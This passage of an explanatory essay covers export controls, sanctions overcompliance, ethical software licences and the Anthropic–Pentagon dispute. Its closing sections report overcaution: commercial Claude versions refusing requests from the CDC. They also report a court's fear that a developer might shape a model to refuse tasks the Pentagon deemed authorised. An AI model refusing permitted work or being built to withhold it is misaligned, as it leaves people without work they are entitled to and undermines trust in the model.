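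China also has a strong reason to leave the rules as they are. Free models win foreign users for Chinese companies and make other countries less dependent on American ones. As the ministry says, open source shares the benefits of AI. The policy also means that a foreign army can get Kimi K3 for free, while a foreign hospital that wants to run ERNIE 5.0 on its own servers has to wait for an export licence. Nothing in the three tests suggests that ERNIE 5.0 is the more dangerous model.

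After a developer publishes a model's weights, a government can still try to control the hardware needed to run it. A user would need about 20 data-centre chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each just to hold Kimi K3's weights at one byte per parameter, and far more to serve many people at once. Chip controls can therefore limit how widely people use a large open model. They are much less effective against a single well-funded group, which can rent 20 chips by the hour or compress the weights to need fewer.

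## How sanctions lead vendors to cut off users

Export controls usually apply to particular products, whereas economic sanctions target a person, an organisation or a place. Sanctions generally forbid dealings with the target whatever the product, so most cover a calendar app as well as a missile simulator. The bans on design software for Russia were unusual among sanctions because they named types of software.

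GitHub's *Global software collaboration in the face of sanctions* (2019) describes two main kinds of US sanctions. One forbids Americans to do business with a whole country or anyone in it. The other forbids dealings with people and organisations on the Treasury's list of "Specially Designated Nationals", wherever they are. It also covers companies at least half owned by listed parties, even if the companies themselves are not listed. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs the system and can grant exceptions through licences. A general licence is a standing permission that anyone may rely on, while a specific licence goes to one applicant.

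Publishing a program takes it outside most export controls, but it does not make a listed person an acceptable partner or customer.

### From a sanctions order to a closed account

OFAC can fine a company that did not know it was dealing with a sanctioned customer. Under most sanctions programmes, the maximum civil penalty per violation is the greater of a fixed sum above $300,000 or twice the transaction's value. A vendor that charges $20 a month would need 1,250 customers for a year to earn $300,000. OFAC often settles for less, but even individuals can owe large sums. According to OFAC's *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations* (2026), in September 2026 one person agreed to pay $1,427,230 after advising a leading Iranian software company, receiving dividends from Iran and buying property there.

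The vendor therefore screens its users by comparing names with the sanctions list and guessing locations from internet addresses and payment records. These clues are poor evidence of who someone is, and they can't show whether a customer in Caracas works for a government ministry or draws cartoons at home.

Next, the company's lawyers have to interpret rules written mainly for banks and shippers of goods. If a service might be forbidden, refusing it loses the company a few subscriptions, while providing it risks a fine and bad publicity. Blocking a whole country is also cheaper than checking each person in it. Refusing business that the law allows, as companies do in these cases, is called overcompliance.

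A vendor's suppliers can limit its choices further. A reader's comment under LWN's *GitHub starts blocking developers in countries facing US trade sanctions* (2019) quotes a notice from GitLab, a GitHub competitor. Google had told GitLab of legal restrictions, so GitLab warned users in six sanctioned places that they might lose access when it moved to Google's servers.

Even so, a vendor still has some choice. It can ask customers for more information, apply for a Treasury licence, keep its free services open or give people time to retrieve their files.

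### GitHub in Iran, Crimea and Syria

GitHub is an American website, owned by Microsoft, where programmers store code and work on it together. In July 2019 it restricted accounts in Iran, Syria, Crimea and other sanctioned places. Its chief executive, Nat Friedman, wrote that the company had tried "to do no more than what is required by the law", as GeekWire reported.

US law restricted the services that American companies could provide to these places, but it already had an exception for some free tools of personal communication. GitHub's restrictions roughly followed that exception. Users could still work on public projects for free, but they lost paid services and private repositories, which are project folders that only invited people can see.

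GitHub concluded that it could not legally let restricted users download or delete the contents of their private repositories. Users with free accounts could regain access only by making a repository public, which they could not reverse. An Iranian student with an unfinished program, for example, had to publish it or leave it inaccessible. GitHub interpreted the law cautiously, but it was more generous than companies that blocked sanctioned countries altogether.

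GitHub screened users by location rather than nationality, so an Iranian living in Berlin should have kept full access, while a German visiting Tehran could have lost some access until she left. Users could appeal if GitHub was wrong about where they lived.

In January 2021 GitHub obtained a specific licence to offer its cloud services, including paid services, in Iran. The effort took two years, according to Telangana Today's *GitHub to operate in Iran after green signal from US* (2021), so few smaller companies could have done the same. Even with the licence, payment processors may reject cards from Iran, and GitHub still lists Iran among the places where it cannot supply Copilot, its AI programming assistant, without further authorisation.

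*The Impact of Sanctions on GitHub Developers and Activities* (Fan, Hovhannisyan and colleagues, 2024) followed 5,743 users who gave Iran as their location and had joined before the restrictions. About 34% stopped contributing while the restrictions applied, and almost 96% of those later returned. The return rate is overstated because the researchers had excluded everyone who made no contributions in 2022, which removed most of the people who had left for good. The users who kept contributing did not necessarily evade the restrictions, since public projects were open to them throughout.

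Syrians waited longer for GitHub to restore private and paid features, which it did only after the United States had relaxed its sanctions and export controls. On 24 August 2026 the State Department went further and removed Syria from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, according to the sanctions blog post *August 24, 2026* (Mr. Sanctions, 2026). The Treasury announced a harsher campaign against Iran on the same day, though the danger posed by GitHub's software had not changed in either country.

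### Adobe in Venezuela

Adobe went well beyond what the law required. In August 2019 President Trump issued an order blocking the property of the Venezuelan government. Two months later Adobe announced that it would deactivate every account in Venezuela except those on Behance, its social network for designers. In a statement published by PetaPixel (2019), the company said the order prohibited "almost all transactions and services" between American companies and people in Venezuela.

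The US order on Venezuela did not ban all dealings with the country's people. Morrison Foerster's *Not Quite Cuba (Yet)*, written when the order was new, rejected the word "embargo" because an embargo covers a country's people as well as its government. OFAC (2023) later agreed, stating that Americans could deal with the Venezuelan people as long as the dealings involved no blocked person or otherwise prohibited conduct.

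The order was difficult for Adobe to apply because it defined the government to include the state oil company, any other business the state controlled and anyone acting for them. A photographer paying by card might have been working for one of these. Winston & Strawn's *Unique Challenges for U.S. Companies* (2019) reported that companies were struggling to interpret the order and that many had asked OFAC for licences or guidance. Adobe could have asked customers whether they worked for the state and suspended only doubtful accounts, but it chose to shut out everyone.

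Adobe at first told customers that the order forbade refunds. A week later it offered refunds to people who had bought directly from its website, according to Tom's Hardware's *Adobe Will Stay in Venezuela After All*. By the deadline at the end of October, it had a US government licence to provide all its creative and document products in Venezuela, and it gave subscribers 90 free days.

Adobe could not identify all its government customers, and the licence meant it no longer had to guess whom it could serve. But the licence does not prove that Adobe had needed permission to serve ordinary Venezuelans, because a company may want one simply to remove doubt.

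### The Russian maintainers of Linux

Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, is free for anyone to copy. Its core program, the kernel, depends on maintainers to review proposed changes to the parts they oversee. In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer, removed about a dozen maintainers, most with Russian email addresses, from the official list. He cited "compliance requirements" and wrote that they could return if they provided "sufficient documentation".

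James Bottomley, another senior developer, explained the removals several days later. He said the lawyers had advised that nobody could be a listed maintainer if their employer was on the OFAC list, subject to a US sanctions programme, or controlled by a listed company. He also apologised for how the project had handled the removals.

US sanctions forbid Americans to provide services to listed parties or receive services from them. Reviewing code with an engineer who works for a listed company could count as either. The law did not bar Russians as such or specify who could appear in the Linux kernel's file of maintainers. The project chose to remove people first and ask for documents afterwards, so a Russian whose employer was not on the sanctions list had to prove it.

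Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, defended the removals. He noted that sanctions were not only an American matter and said that, as a Finn, he was not going to support Russian aggression. His remarks led some developers to see a legal precaution as a political stand. The former maintainers lost a position of trust in a shared project, but they could still download, change and use the kernel, and their earlier work stayed in it.

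### Microsoft, a prosecutor and an oil refiner

In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on people connected with the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Karim Khan, the court's chief prosecutor, was the first person listed. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

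Microsoft confirmed that Khan, the sanctioned official, had been disconnected from its services, but its president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had ever stopped or suspended services to the court. Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court throughout. Both accounts are consistent with Khan losing his mailbox, but they differ over responsibility. In the first, Microsoft cut him off, while in the second, the court took part in the process. The public statements do not establish who made the decision.

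An American company may not serve a listed person without authorisation, so Microsoft had little choice about Khan himself. The law did not require it to cut off the court, which was not on the list, and Microsoft kept serving it. Microsoft could have applied for a licence to keep Khan's mailbox open, but whether it did is not public.

Microsoft had much more discretion with Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner about 49% owned by the Russian state company Rosneft. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and four days later Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, complaining that it had lost access to its own data and to products it had paid for.

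Neither India nor the United States had sanctioned Nayara. EU sanctions bind companies established in the EU and business done there, so they could affect Microsoft's European subsidiaries, but they do not generally govern an American company's dealings with an Indian one. The EU also forbids giving "economic resources" to listed companies, but it was arguable whether an email subscription counts as one. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July and said it was talking to the EU about continuing them. The sanctions had not changed in the meantime, so either the law had never clearly required the cut-off, or Microsoft decided to accept some legal risk once it faced a lawsuit and an angry customer in a large market.

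### The American exception for Iranians

The US government knew that its sanctions could cut people off from the tools they needed to communicate. In 2010 it permitted some free communication services for Iranians, and in 2014 widened the exception. On 21 September 2022 Iran's government shut down most internet access during protests over the death of Mahsa Amini in the custody of the morality police. Two days later the Treasury issued General License D-2.

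The U.S. Treasury (2022) said the new permission was meant to help Iranians "counter the government's efforts to surveil and censor them". It added social media, video calls, online learning and supporting cloud services, and kept earlier permissions for virus protection and anti-censorship tools. Companies also no longer had to check that communications were "personal".

OFAC's General License D-2 still requires software covered by the US dual-use rules to belong to a lightly controlled class, such as mass-market encryption. But the customer's identity matters more, as the table shows.

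| Service or software | Private user in Iran | Iranian ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Free, publicly available email | Permitted | Permitted |
| Paid video calls | Permitted | Not permitted |
| Free anti-censorship program | Permitted | Permitted if publicly available |
| Hosting for an online shop in Iran | Not permitted | Not permitted |

The exception for encrypted tools in the American embargo on Iran is as political as the embargo itself. In the 1990s American officials restricted encryption because it let foreigners hide their messages. In 2022 they wanted Iranians to have encrypted tools so that they could hide their messages from Tehran.

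The updated US general licence for Iran has not removed companies' reasons for caution. A cloud provider whose foreign customer serves Iranians must confirm that the customer is not blocked and offers a permitted type of product, according to Global Compliance News' *United States OFAC issues updated Iran general license* (2022). Scoop's *The World Must Support People Of Iran* reported that the human-rights group Access Now urged companies to "comply, and not overcomply".

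Jafarbeklou (2026), in *The Right to Science Under Siege*, reports that Google's Gemini chatbot and Docker, a tool for packaging software, refused connections in tests from Tehran in December 2025. She blames overcompliance, and argues that checking which users are civilian students costs companies far more than they could earn in Iran. This is plausible, but a refused connection does not show the legal reason for it. D-2 names automated translation but not AI chatbots, and it does not cover every programming tool. She also lists GitHub among the blocked services, which conflicts with GitHub's account of its licence.

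The refusals can defeat the exception's purpose. Students turn to unverified services that disguise their location and may expose their data. The National Iranian American Council, an advocacy group, argued that American companies also made Iranians more dependent on their government's national internet by blocking them (NIAC).

OFAC wrote D-2, the communications exception, into its permanent regulations in May 2024. In August and September 2026 it suspended Iran licences for academic exchanges, conferences, family remittances and aircraft safety, among others, but *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026) does not list the communications exception among them. On 10 September, however, OFAC began applying a presumption of denial to most new applications for specific licences. A company seeking a licence like the one GitHub obtained in 2021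 would now probably be refused.

US sanctions also put pressure on vendors outside the United States. In August 2026 the Treasury added technology to the sectors of Iran's economy in which foreigners can face "secondary" sanctions for doing significant business. Davis Polk's *U.S. continues to ratchet up sanctions against trade with Iran* describes this as more a signal of priorities than a new power, but a European software company may still act on it. The declared aims of reopening the Strait of Hormuz and reaching a peace agreement do not depend on what any software can do.

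### Moving away from foreign vendors

The International Criminal Court confirmed in autumn 2025 that it would replace Microsoft's office programs with openDesk, a set of open-source tools from a company owned by the German government. By then, the United States had sanctioned some of the court's judges. One of them, Nicolas Guillou of France, who was listed in August 2025, told *Le Monde* that American companies had closed his accounts.

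Governments have been making similar changes. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving more than 40,000 official mailboxes off Microsoft's systems in October 2025 and expected to save over €15 million in software licence fees in 2026. In January 2026 France announced that its civil servants would replace Zoom, Microsoft Teams and other foreign video services with Visio, a French government tool, by 2027. In April its digital directorate said it would move its own computers from Windows to Linux.

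Sanctions are only one reason for these decisions. Schleswig-Holstein had started planning years before Khan lost his mailbox, and governments also want to save money, protect data and support local companies. India has moved the email of about 1.2 million government employees to a system run by the Indian company Zoho, but it awarded the contract in 2023, well before Microsoft cut off Nayara. Governments can also abandon the moves they announce. Munich spent years moving its offices to Linux and then voted in 2017 to return to Windows.

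Microsoft has tried to keep its European customers by promising to fight in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. The promise covers the shutdown of a whole institution or country, but it would do little for someone in Khan's position, because a government can add one person to a sanctions list without ordering Microsoft to do anything.

Running open-source software on one's own servers gives better protection because no vendor can close the account, though it does not guarantee help from the people who maintain the program. If the United States sanctioned the court itself, American developers might have to stop working with its staff, as the Linux developers did with some Russians, but the court's email would keep running.

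## Software licences and terms that exclude users or uses

Vendors can also refuse customers who are not under government sanctions and forbid legal uses of their software. They do this in the software licence or, for programs that run on their own servers, in the terms of service. Anyone who publishes software can set such terms without official approval, including a student who posts a program on GitHub. But many restrictive clauses have little to do with the author's opinions.

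### Four kinds of clause

| What the clause does | Example | Wording | Whose choice it mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes export law on to the customer | Apple's licences for Mac software and iTunes | No use "for any purposes prohibited by United States law" | The government's |
| Disclaims liability for hazardous uses | Sun Microsystems' licence for the Java programming language | "not designed or intended for use in" nuclear facilities | The vendor's, to avoid lawsuits |
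| Sets an ethical limit | The licence for early JSON software | "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil" | The author's |
| Sets conditions on an AI model | The licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion | No use "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation" | Partly the law's, partly the developers' |

Apple's clause goes on to name the design and production of nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons. The list closely follows the end-use controls in the EAR, which require a licence to export even ordinary items if the exporter knows they are meant for such weapons. Apple uses much the same text whatever the product does, so the clause appears even in the terms for a music player, which has amused people for years. The clause lets Apple show that it warned its customers and gives it a reason to end the contract, but it is almost no evidence of the company's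 own values.

Sun's Java licence mentioned nuclear facilities because Sun did not want to pay for an accident. A program reliable enough for web pages may not be reliable enough to control a reactor. A power-station engineer could still use Java at their own risk.

In 2002, the programmer Douglas Crockford added a sentence to a standard open-source licence requiring that the software be used for good, not evil. He later joked that he had wanted to do his part while the president was pursuing evildoers. IBM's lawyers could not promise that none of its customers would do evil, so they asked for an exception. Crockford gave "IBM, its customers, partners, and minions" permission to use one of his programs for evil.

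Crockford left it to users to decide what counts as evil. The Hippocratic License, which the programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke published in 2019, refers to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights instead. Its first version banned activities that "actively and knowingly endanger, harm, or otherwise threaten" people's well-being in violation of the declaration. Later versions let authors add modules, for example against mass surveillance or military activities. The declaration is clearer than "evil", but governments wrote it mainly for themselves, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a debt collector or an arms manufacturer violates it.

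Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) apply similar limits to AI models. The developers of Stable Diffusion and of BLOOM, a large language model, adopted versions of them in 2022. Anyone who passes on such a model, modified or not, must pass on the restrictions too. Some restrictions, such as the ban on illegal uses, only repeat the law. The ban on medical advice goes further, because many countries allow doctors to use software for that purpose. This ban has a technical basis, since the models make mistakes, but it forbids the use altogether, whereas Sun only warned users.

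### Meta's changing terms for Llama

Meta lets people download the weights of its Llama models, but its licence and usage policy exclude some users and uses. The policy for Llama 2, released in 2023, banned "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Meta chose to ban military use, since American law did not require it to.

On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some linked to the army, had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta replied that the use was unauthorised. Three days later it announced that American national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, could use Llama. It made similar exceptions for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in September 2025 for several other American allies, NATO and European Union institutions.

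Meta's exceptions to its ban on military use of Llama followed America's alliances, since the model had not become any safer for soldiers to use. Meta was fairly open about this, arguing that the United States and other democracies would benefit if American open models did better than Chinese ones. The policy had become a private version of an export control, except that Meta could not stop a foreign army from using weights it had already downloaded.

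Other Llama terms protect Meta's business. A company must ask Meta for separate permission, which Meta can refuse, if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released. This affects only a few very large competitors. Meta did not license Llama 4, released in 2025, to people living in the European Union or companies based there, though it did license the model in other European countries such as Switzerland. Meta had earlier withheld another model from Europe and blamed unpredictable regulation. The exclusion reduced Meta's legal risk and may also have put pressure on European regulators.

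### Copyright conditions and contractual promises

A clause matters more if breaking it infringes copyright. Copying a program normally requires the owner's permission. If the owner gives permission only on a condition, someone who copies the program and breaks the condition may be infringing. If the clause is just a promise, breaking it is only a breach of contract.

The owner has much stronger remedies under copyright law than under contract law. In the United States, a court can award up to $150,000 for each work that someone deliberately infringes, if the owner registered the work in time. In a contract case, the owner can sue only someone who accepted the contract and usually has to prove a financial loss, which Crockford would not suffer if a dictator used his code.

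*Jacobsen v. Katzer*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2008, concerned software for model trains. Robert Jacobsen gave the code away under a licence that let people copy and change it provided that they credited the authors and described their changes. Matthew Katzer's company used some of the files in a commercial product without doing so. The trial judge saw at most a breach of contract. The appeals court disagreed, holding that "provided that" created a condition and that the condition protected real interests even though Jacobsen charged nothing. The ruling made open-source licences much easier to enforce.

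An author who adds an ethical clause to a software licence may not be able to enforce it through copyright. *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a Ninth Circuit case, concerned Glider, a program that played the online game World of Warcraft automatically while the user was away. Blizzard, the game's publisher, banned such programs in its terms and argued that players who used them infringed its copyright. The judges held that the ban was only a promise, and that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the breach is linked to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. Otherwise, they warned, a software company could "designate any disfavored conduct during software use as copyright infringement".

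Most ethical clauses resemble Blizzard's ban, which governed what people did while using the game, more than Jacobsen's conditions, which governed how people copied and distributed his code. A company that uses Hippocratic-licensed code in a system for tracking dissidents copies the code exactly as a hospital would. Courts have hardly tested these clauses. Even if an author writes one as an explicit condition, a court that follows *MDY* might still treat a breach as a contract matter. It might also find a word like "evil" too vague to enforce.

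Licence restrictions on AI models may be harder to enforce than those on other software, because American copyright protects only human authorship. People design the training process, but a computer calculates the model's weights, and lawyers disagree about whether anyone owns a copyright in them. If nobody does, a developer such as Meta can rely only on its contract, and someone who gets the weights from a file-sharing site may never have accepted it. The first Llama model leaked this way in March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving it to approved researchers.

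### Finding out and cutting off

An author can enforce a clause only after learning that someone has broken it, which is hard with downloaded software. A program on an army's closed network sends no report to its author, and an intelligence agency will not publish a list of the code it uses. The Hippocratic License can therefore mainly deter companies whose lawyers read licences before any code is used, and those companies are unlikely to be the worst offenders.

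A vendor that runs the program itself can enforce its terms much more easily than most open-source authors can. It can see when and from where customers connect, and it can close an account in minutes without a court order. The customer then has to sue to get the service back, as Nayara Energy did after Microsoft suspended its email, whereas in a licence dispute it is usually the licensor who has to sue.

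Software vendors miss many violations of their terms, because they often promise not to look at business customers' data and because some users lie about who they are. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in violation of Anthropic's terms.

### Why open-source licences may not exclude anyone

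Ethical clauses conflict with a basic principle of free and open-source software. The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' control over programs, lists the freedom to run a program "for any purpose" first among the freedoms users should have. The Open Source Initiative certifies licences against a ten-point definition of open source. Criterion 5 forbids discrimination against "any person or group of persons", and criterion 6 forbids restricting use in "a specific field of endeavor", such as business or genetic research.

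Bruce Perens, who wrote most of the Open Source Definition, wanted to prevent restrictions like the one the University of California, Berkeley placed on an electronic design program, which barred the South African police from using it. He thought the aim laudable under apartheid, but the ban remained in the licence after apartheid ended, and people who modified old copies had to keep it. Such a clause can be harder to remove than a government sanction, which can be repealed in a day, because copies of the program may carry it for decades.

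Restrictions from different authors also accumulate. A modern web application may use hundreds of free components. If one author bans military use, another fossil fuels and a third abortion clinics, the developer of a hospital website has to check every restriction, and the hospital's lawyers may decide that paid software is simpler. Crockford's single sentence led the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees hundreds of open-source projects, to tell them in 2016 to stop using code under the JSON licence.

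Richard Stallman, the founder of the free-software movement, also objects on principle. He thinks an author should have no power over what other people do with their own computers, even if the author would use it well.

Under the Open Source Initiative's rules, an approved licence may remind users that they have to obey export laws, but it may not make obeying them a condition of the licence. Unlike a reminder, a condition would still bind everyone who receives the code after a government changed the law, and in places where the law does not apply, so one country's foreign policy would become a term of a worldwide licence.

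### The ethical-source reply

Supporters of ethical licences, who call their approach "ethical source", answer that the freedom to run a program protects only the people who run it. If the police use free software to track someone, the licence does not protect her, because she is not the user. Unpaid programmers may also reasonably refuse to help someone they believe is doing harm.

A dispute in September 2019 showed how little control an ordinary open-source licence gives developers over who uses their code. Seth Vargo, a former employee of the software company Chef, learned that it was selling to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. He removed some of his code from the internet, which disrupted Chef's customers. He could not legally withdraw his permission to use the code, and Chef republished it within hours. A few days later, after protests by employees and others, the company announced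 that it would not renew its contracts with the agency. Publicity had achieved much of what an ethical clause in the licence would have aimed for.

Ehmke's supporters also point out that open-source licences already contain moral choices. The GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers Linux, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code, because its authors think users should be able to study and change the software they use. Defenders of open source can reply that the GPL restricts how people distribute a program but leaves everyone free to run it. This distinction is real, and the courts relied on roughly the same one when they ruled for Jacobsen and against Blizzard.

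Refusing to discriminate between users or uses is a political position, since it leaves decisions about harmful uses to each country's laws and courts instead of programmers. The Free Software Foundation calls its own cause political. A person may support non-discrimination for the same reason they want the post office to deliver every party's letters. This approach works well where the law protects people but badly where the government abuses them. It does not favour any particular user, though, and a programmer can support it while despising some of the people who run her code.

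The practical arguments against ethical clauses are stronger than the charge that they bring politics into software. The clauses are hard to enforce, deter cautious companies more than ruthless ones, and are difficult to remove once they are out of date. Most of these objections are weaker when the company that sets the terms also runs the software, because it can change the terms and close accounts. Three disputes since 2025 have involved such companies, although in the last one the customer ran much of the software on its own systems.

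### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the *Guardian*, with the Israeli-Palestinian publication *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that the Israeli army's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The unit intercepts communications, much as the NSA does. Many of the recordings were in a data centre in the Netherlands.

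Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. "We do not provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians", he wrote, adding that Microsoft had applied this principle worldwide for more than two decades.

Microsoft was enforcing its own rule, since neither the United States nor Israel had ordered the withdrawal. The rule restricted a use, and Microsoft kept the Israeli military as a customer for other services, including cybersecurity. That supports Smith's claim that the company was acting on a general principle and had not joined a boycott. But in May, after an earlier review, Microsoft had said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It acted only after journalists had published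 much more detailed evidence and its employees had protested for months.

Microsoft had promised its customers privacy, so it did not read the unit's files. Its investigators relied on its own business records, which supported parts of the newspaper's account. A vendor that keeps such a promise may not notice even a large breach of its terms until an outsider reveals it.

The withdrawal probably did little to stop the surveillance. According to the *Guardian*, the unit moved its data out of the Dutch data centre within days of the first report and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. One vendor's refusal, like one country's export control, is weak when the customer can go elsewhere. It can still delay the customer and cost it money, and it alerts the next vendor to what it is being asked to do.

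### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China. On 5 September 2025, it extended the ban to companies anywhere in the world that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another place it does not serve. A games studio in Singapore with a Chinese parent company lost access, while a local competitor with a 49% Chinese shareholder could keep it.

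US sanctions apply a similar ownership test only to listed parties, but Anthropic treated every company based in China as a risk. It argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data and cooperate with the intelligence services, and that their subsidiaries could use Claude to help China's military or to train competing models through distillation.

These risks are real, but ownership is only a rough guide to them. A Chinese-owned restaurant chain in Malaysia is unlikely to help the army, and a hostile state can use a front company with no declared Chinese owners. The rule is simple to apply when owners are honest and public, but the 24,000 fraudulent accounts suggest that other owners can easily evade it.

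Anthropic also had a commercial interest in keeping its best models away from competitors. But the rule cost it sales, worth hundreds of millions of dollars according to an executive interviewed by the *Financial Times*. The company had long campaigned for stricter American controls on chip exports to China, so the rule matched its stated political views. No American law required the rule at the time. Nine months later, the government imposed a much broader ban, barring all foreigners from two of Anthropic's models.

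### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Their terms were looser than the public's and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But the terms always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system attacks people without human control.

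In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but insisted on keeping those two. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which gives the fullest account of the negotiations, describes the policy as a "purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the ban.

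Anthropic gave different kinds of reasons for the two restrictions. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to choose whom to kill, a technical objection that could eventually cease to apply as models improve. Its main worry about surveillance was that AI might work too well, because it lets a government use Americans' data in ways that lawmakers never anticipated when they wrote the existing laws. That is a political judgement about how much power a government should have. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

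The Pentagon's main argument was that Congress and the courts determine what the military may lawfully do, and that a company adding its own limits is asking for a power nobody elected it to hold. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, said the company's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception. Waiting for a supplier to respond could be dangerous in a military emergency.

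The Pentagon has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the two clauses would have restricted it little in practice. A buyer may still reasonably object to a limit it does not expect to reach, especially when the two sides could disagree about what counts as "mass surveillance". The Pentagon was entitled to choose a supplier that accepted its terms, and Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many to choose from.

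### The supply-chain-risk designation

Besides changing suppliers, the government threatened Anthropic. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the government's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump accused it of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. This would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

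The formal designation followed in early March and was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. It excluded Anthropic from certain defence purchases, directly or as a subcontractor. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, no other American company had received such a designation by September 2026.

In 2010, Congress created the first of the two powers that Hegseth used because it was worried about attacks through globally sourced computer equipment. It defined a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. In a four-page memorandum, Michael argued that Anthropic posed such a risk because it could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the risk had grown when the company insisted on its terms and became "increasingly hostile"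 in the press.

### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth relied on two separate laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a court filing, and the company had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Early ruling | Designation suspended on 26 March | Suspension refused on 8 April |
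| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Next step | Government's appeal against the March ruling, still open in October | Anthropic's request for a rehearing, undecided on 20 November |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that the government had denied the company a fair hearing and that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. She cancelled the designation under section 3252 and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, and barred the government from carrying out the president's order. The Pentagon could still lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

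Judge Lin relied heavily on what officials had done. Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security only days before he called Anthropic a threat. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Other agencies later worked with Anthropic on Mythos. By the time of the ruling, the government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, and argued instead that it could not trust the company.

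The judges in Washington deferred much more to the government. In April they refused to suspend the second designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

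*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's central point, that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. In other words, a company that could not enforce its terms by contract might build them into the next model.

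The government's best argument is that a model might refuse its requests. Anthropic trains its models to follow certain values, and some commercial versions refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency. Anthropic cannot alter a model the Pentagon is already running, but the Pentagon would need to replace it, and testers cannot try every situation in which a new model might refuse.

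However, an honest refusal is very different from sabotage. Judge Lin found no evidence that the health agency thought Anthropic had acted maliciously, or even negligently. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before they approve it, and could reject one that refused too much. Any developer could train unwanted behaviour into a model, so the argument depends on whether Anthropic was less trustworthy than other developers. The main evidence for that was its refusal to change two clauses and its public criticism of the Pentagon. A company secretly planning to disable Claude would have had little reason to argue openly about the contract for months.

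The dispute also shows the value of court review. The Administrative Procedure Act, which does not cover most export decisions, applied to the designation in the San Francisco case, so the government had to produce its memorandum. The public could then see how much of the government's case rested on Anthropic's behaviour in the negotiations and in the press. Commerce has never had to produce a comparable record for its order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

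For now, the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. Judge Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic's other business with federal agencies and defence contractors. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the judges to grant the request, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

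## Does restricting software show that it is not neutral?

The simplest argument from restriction to non-neutrality has three steps:

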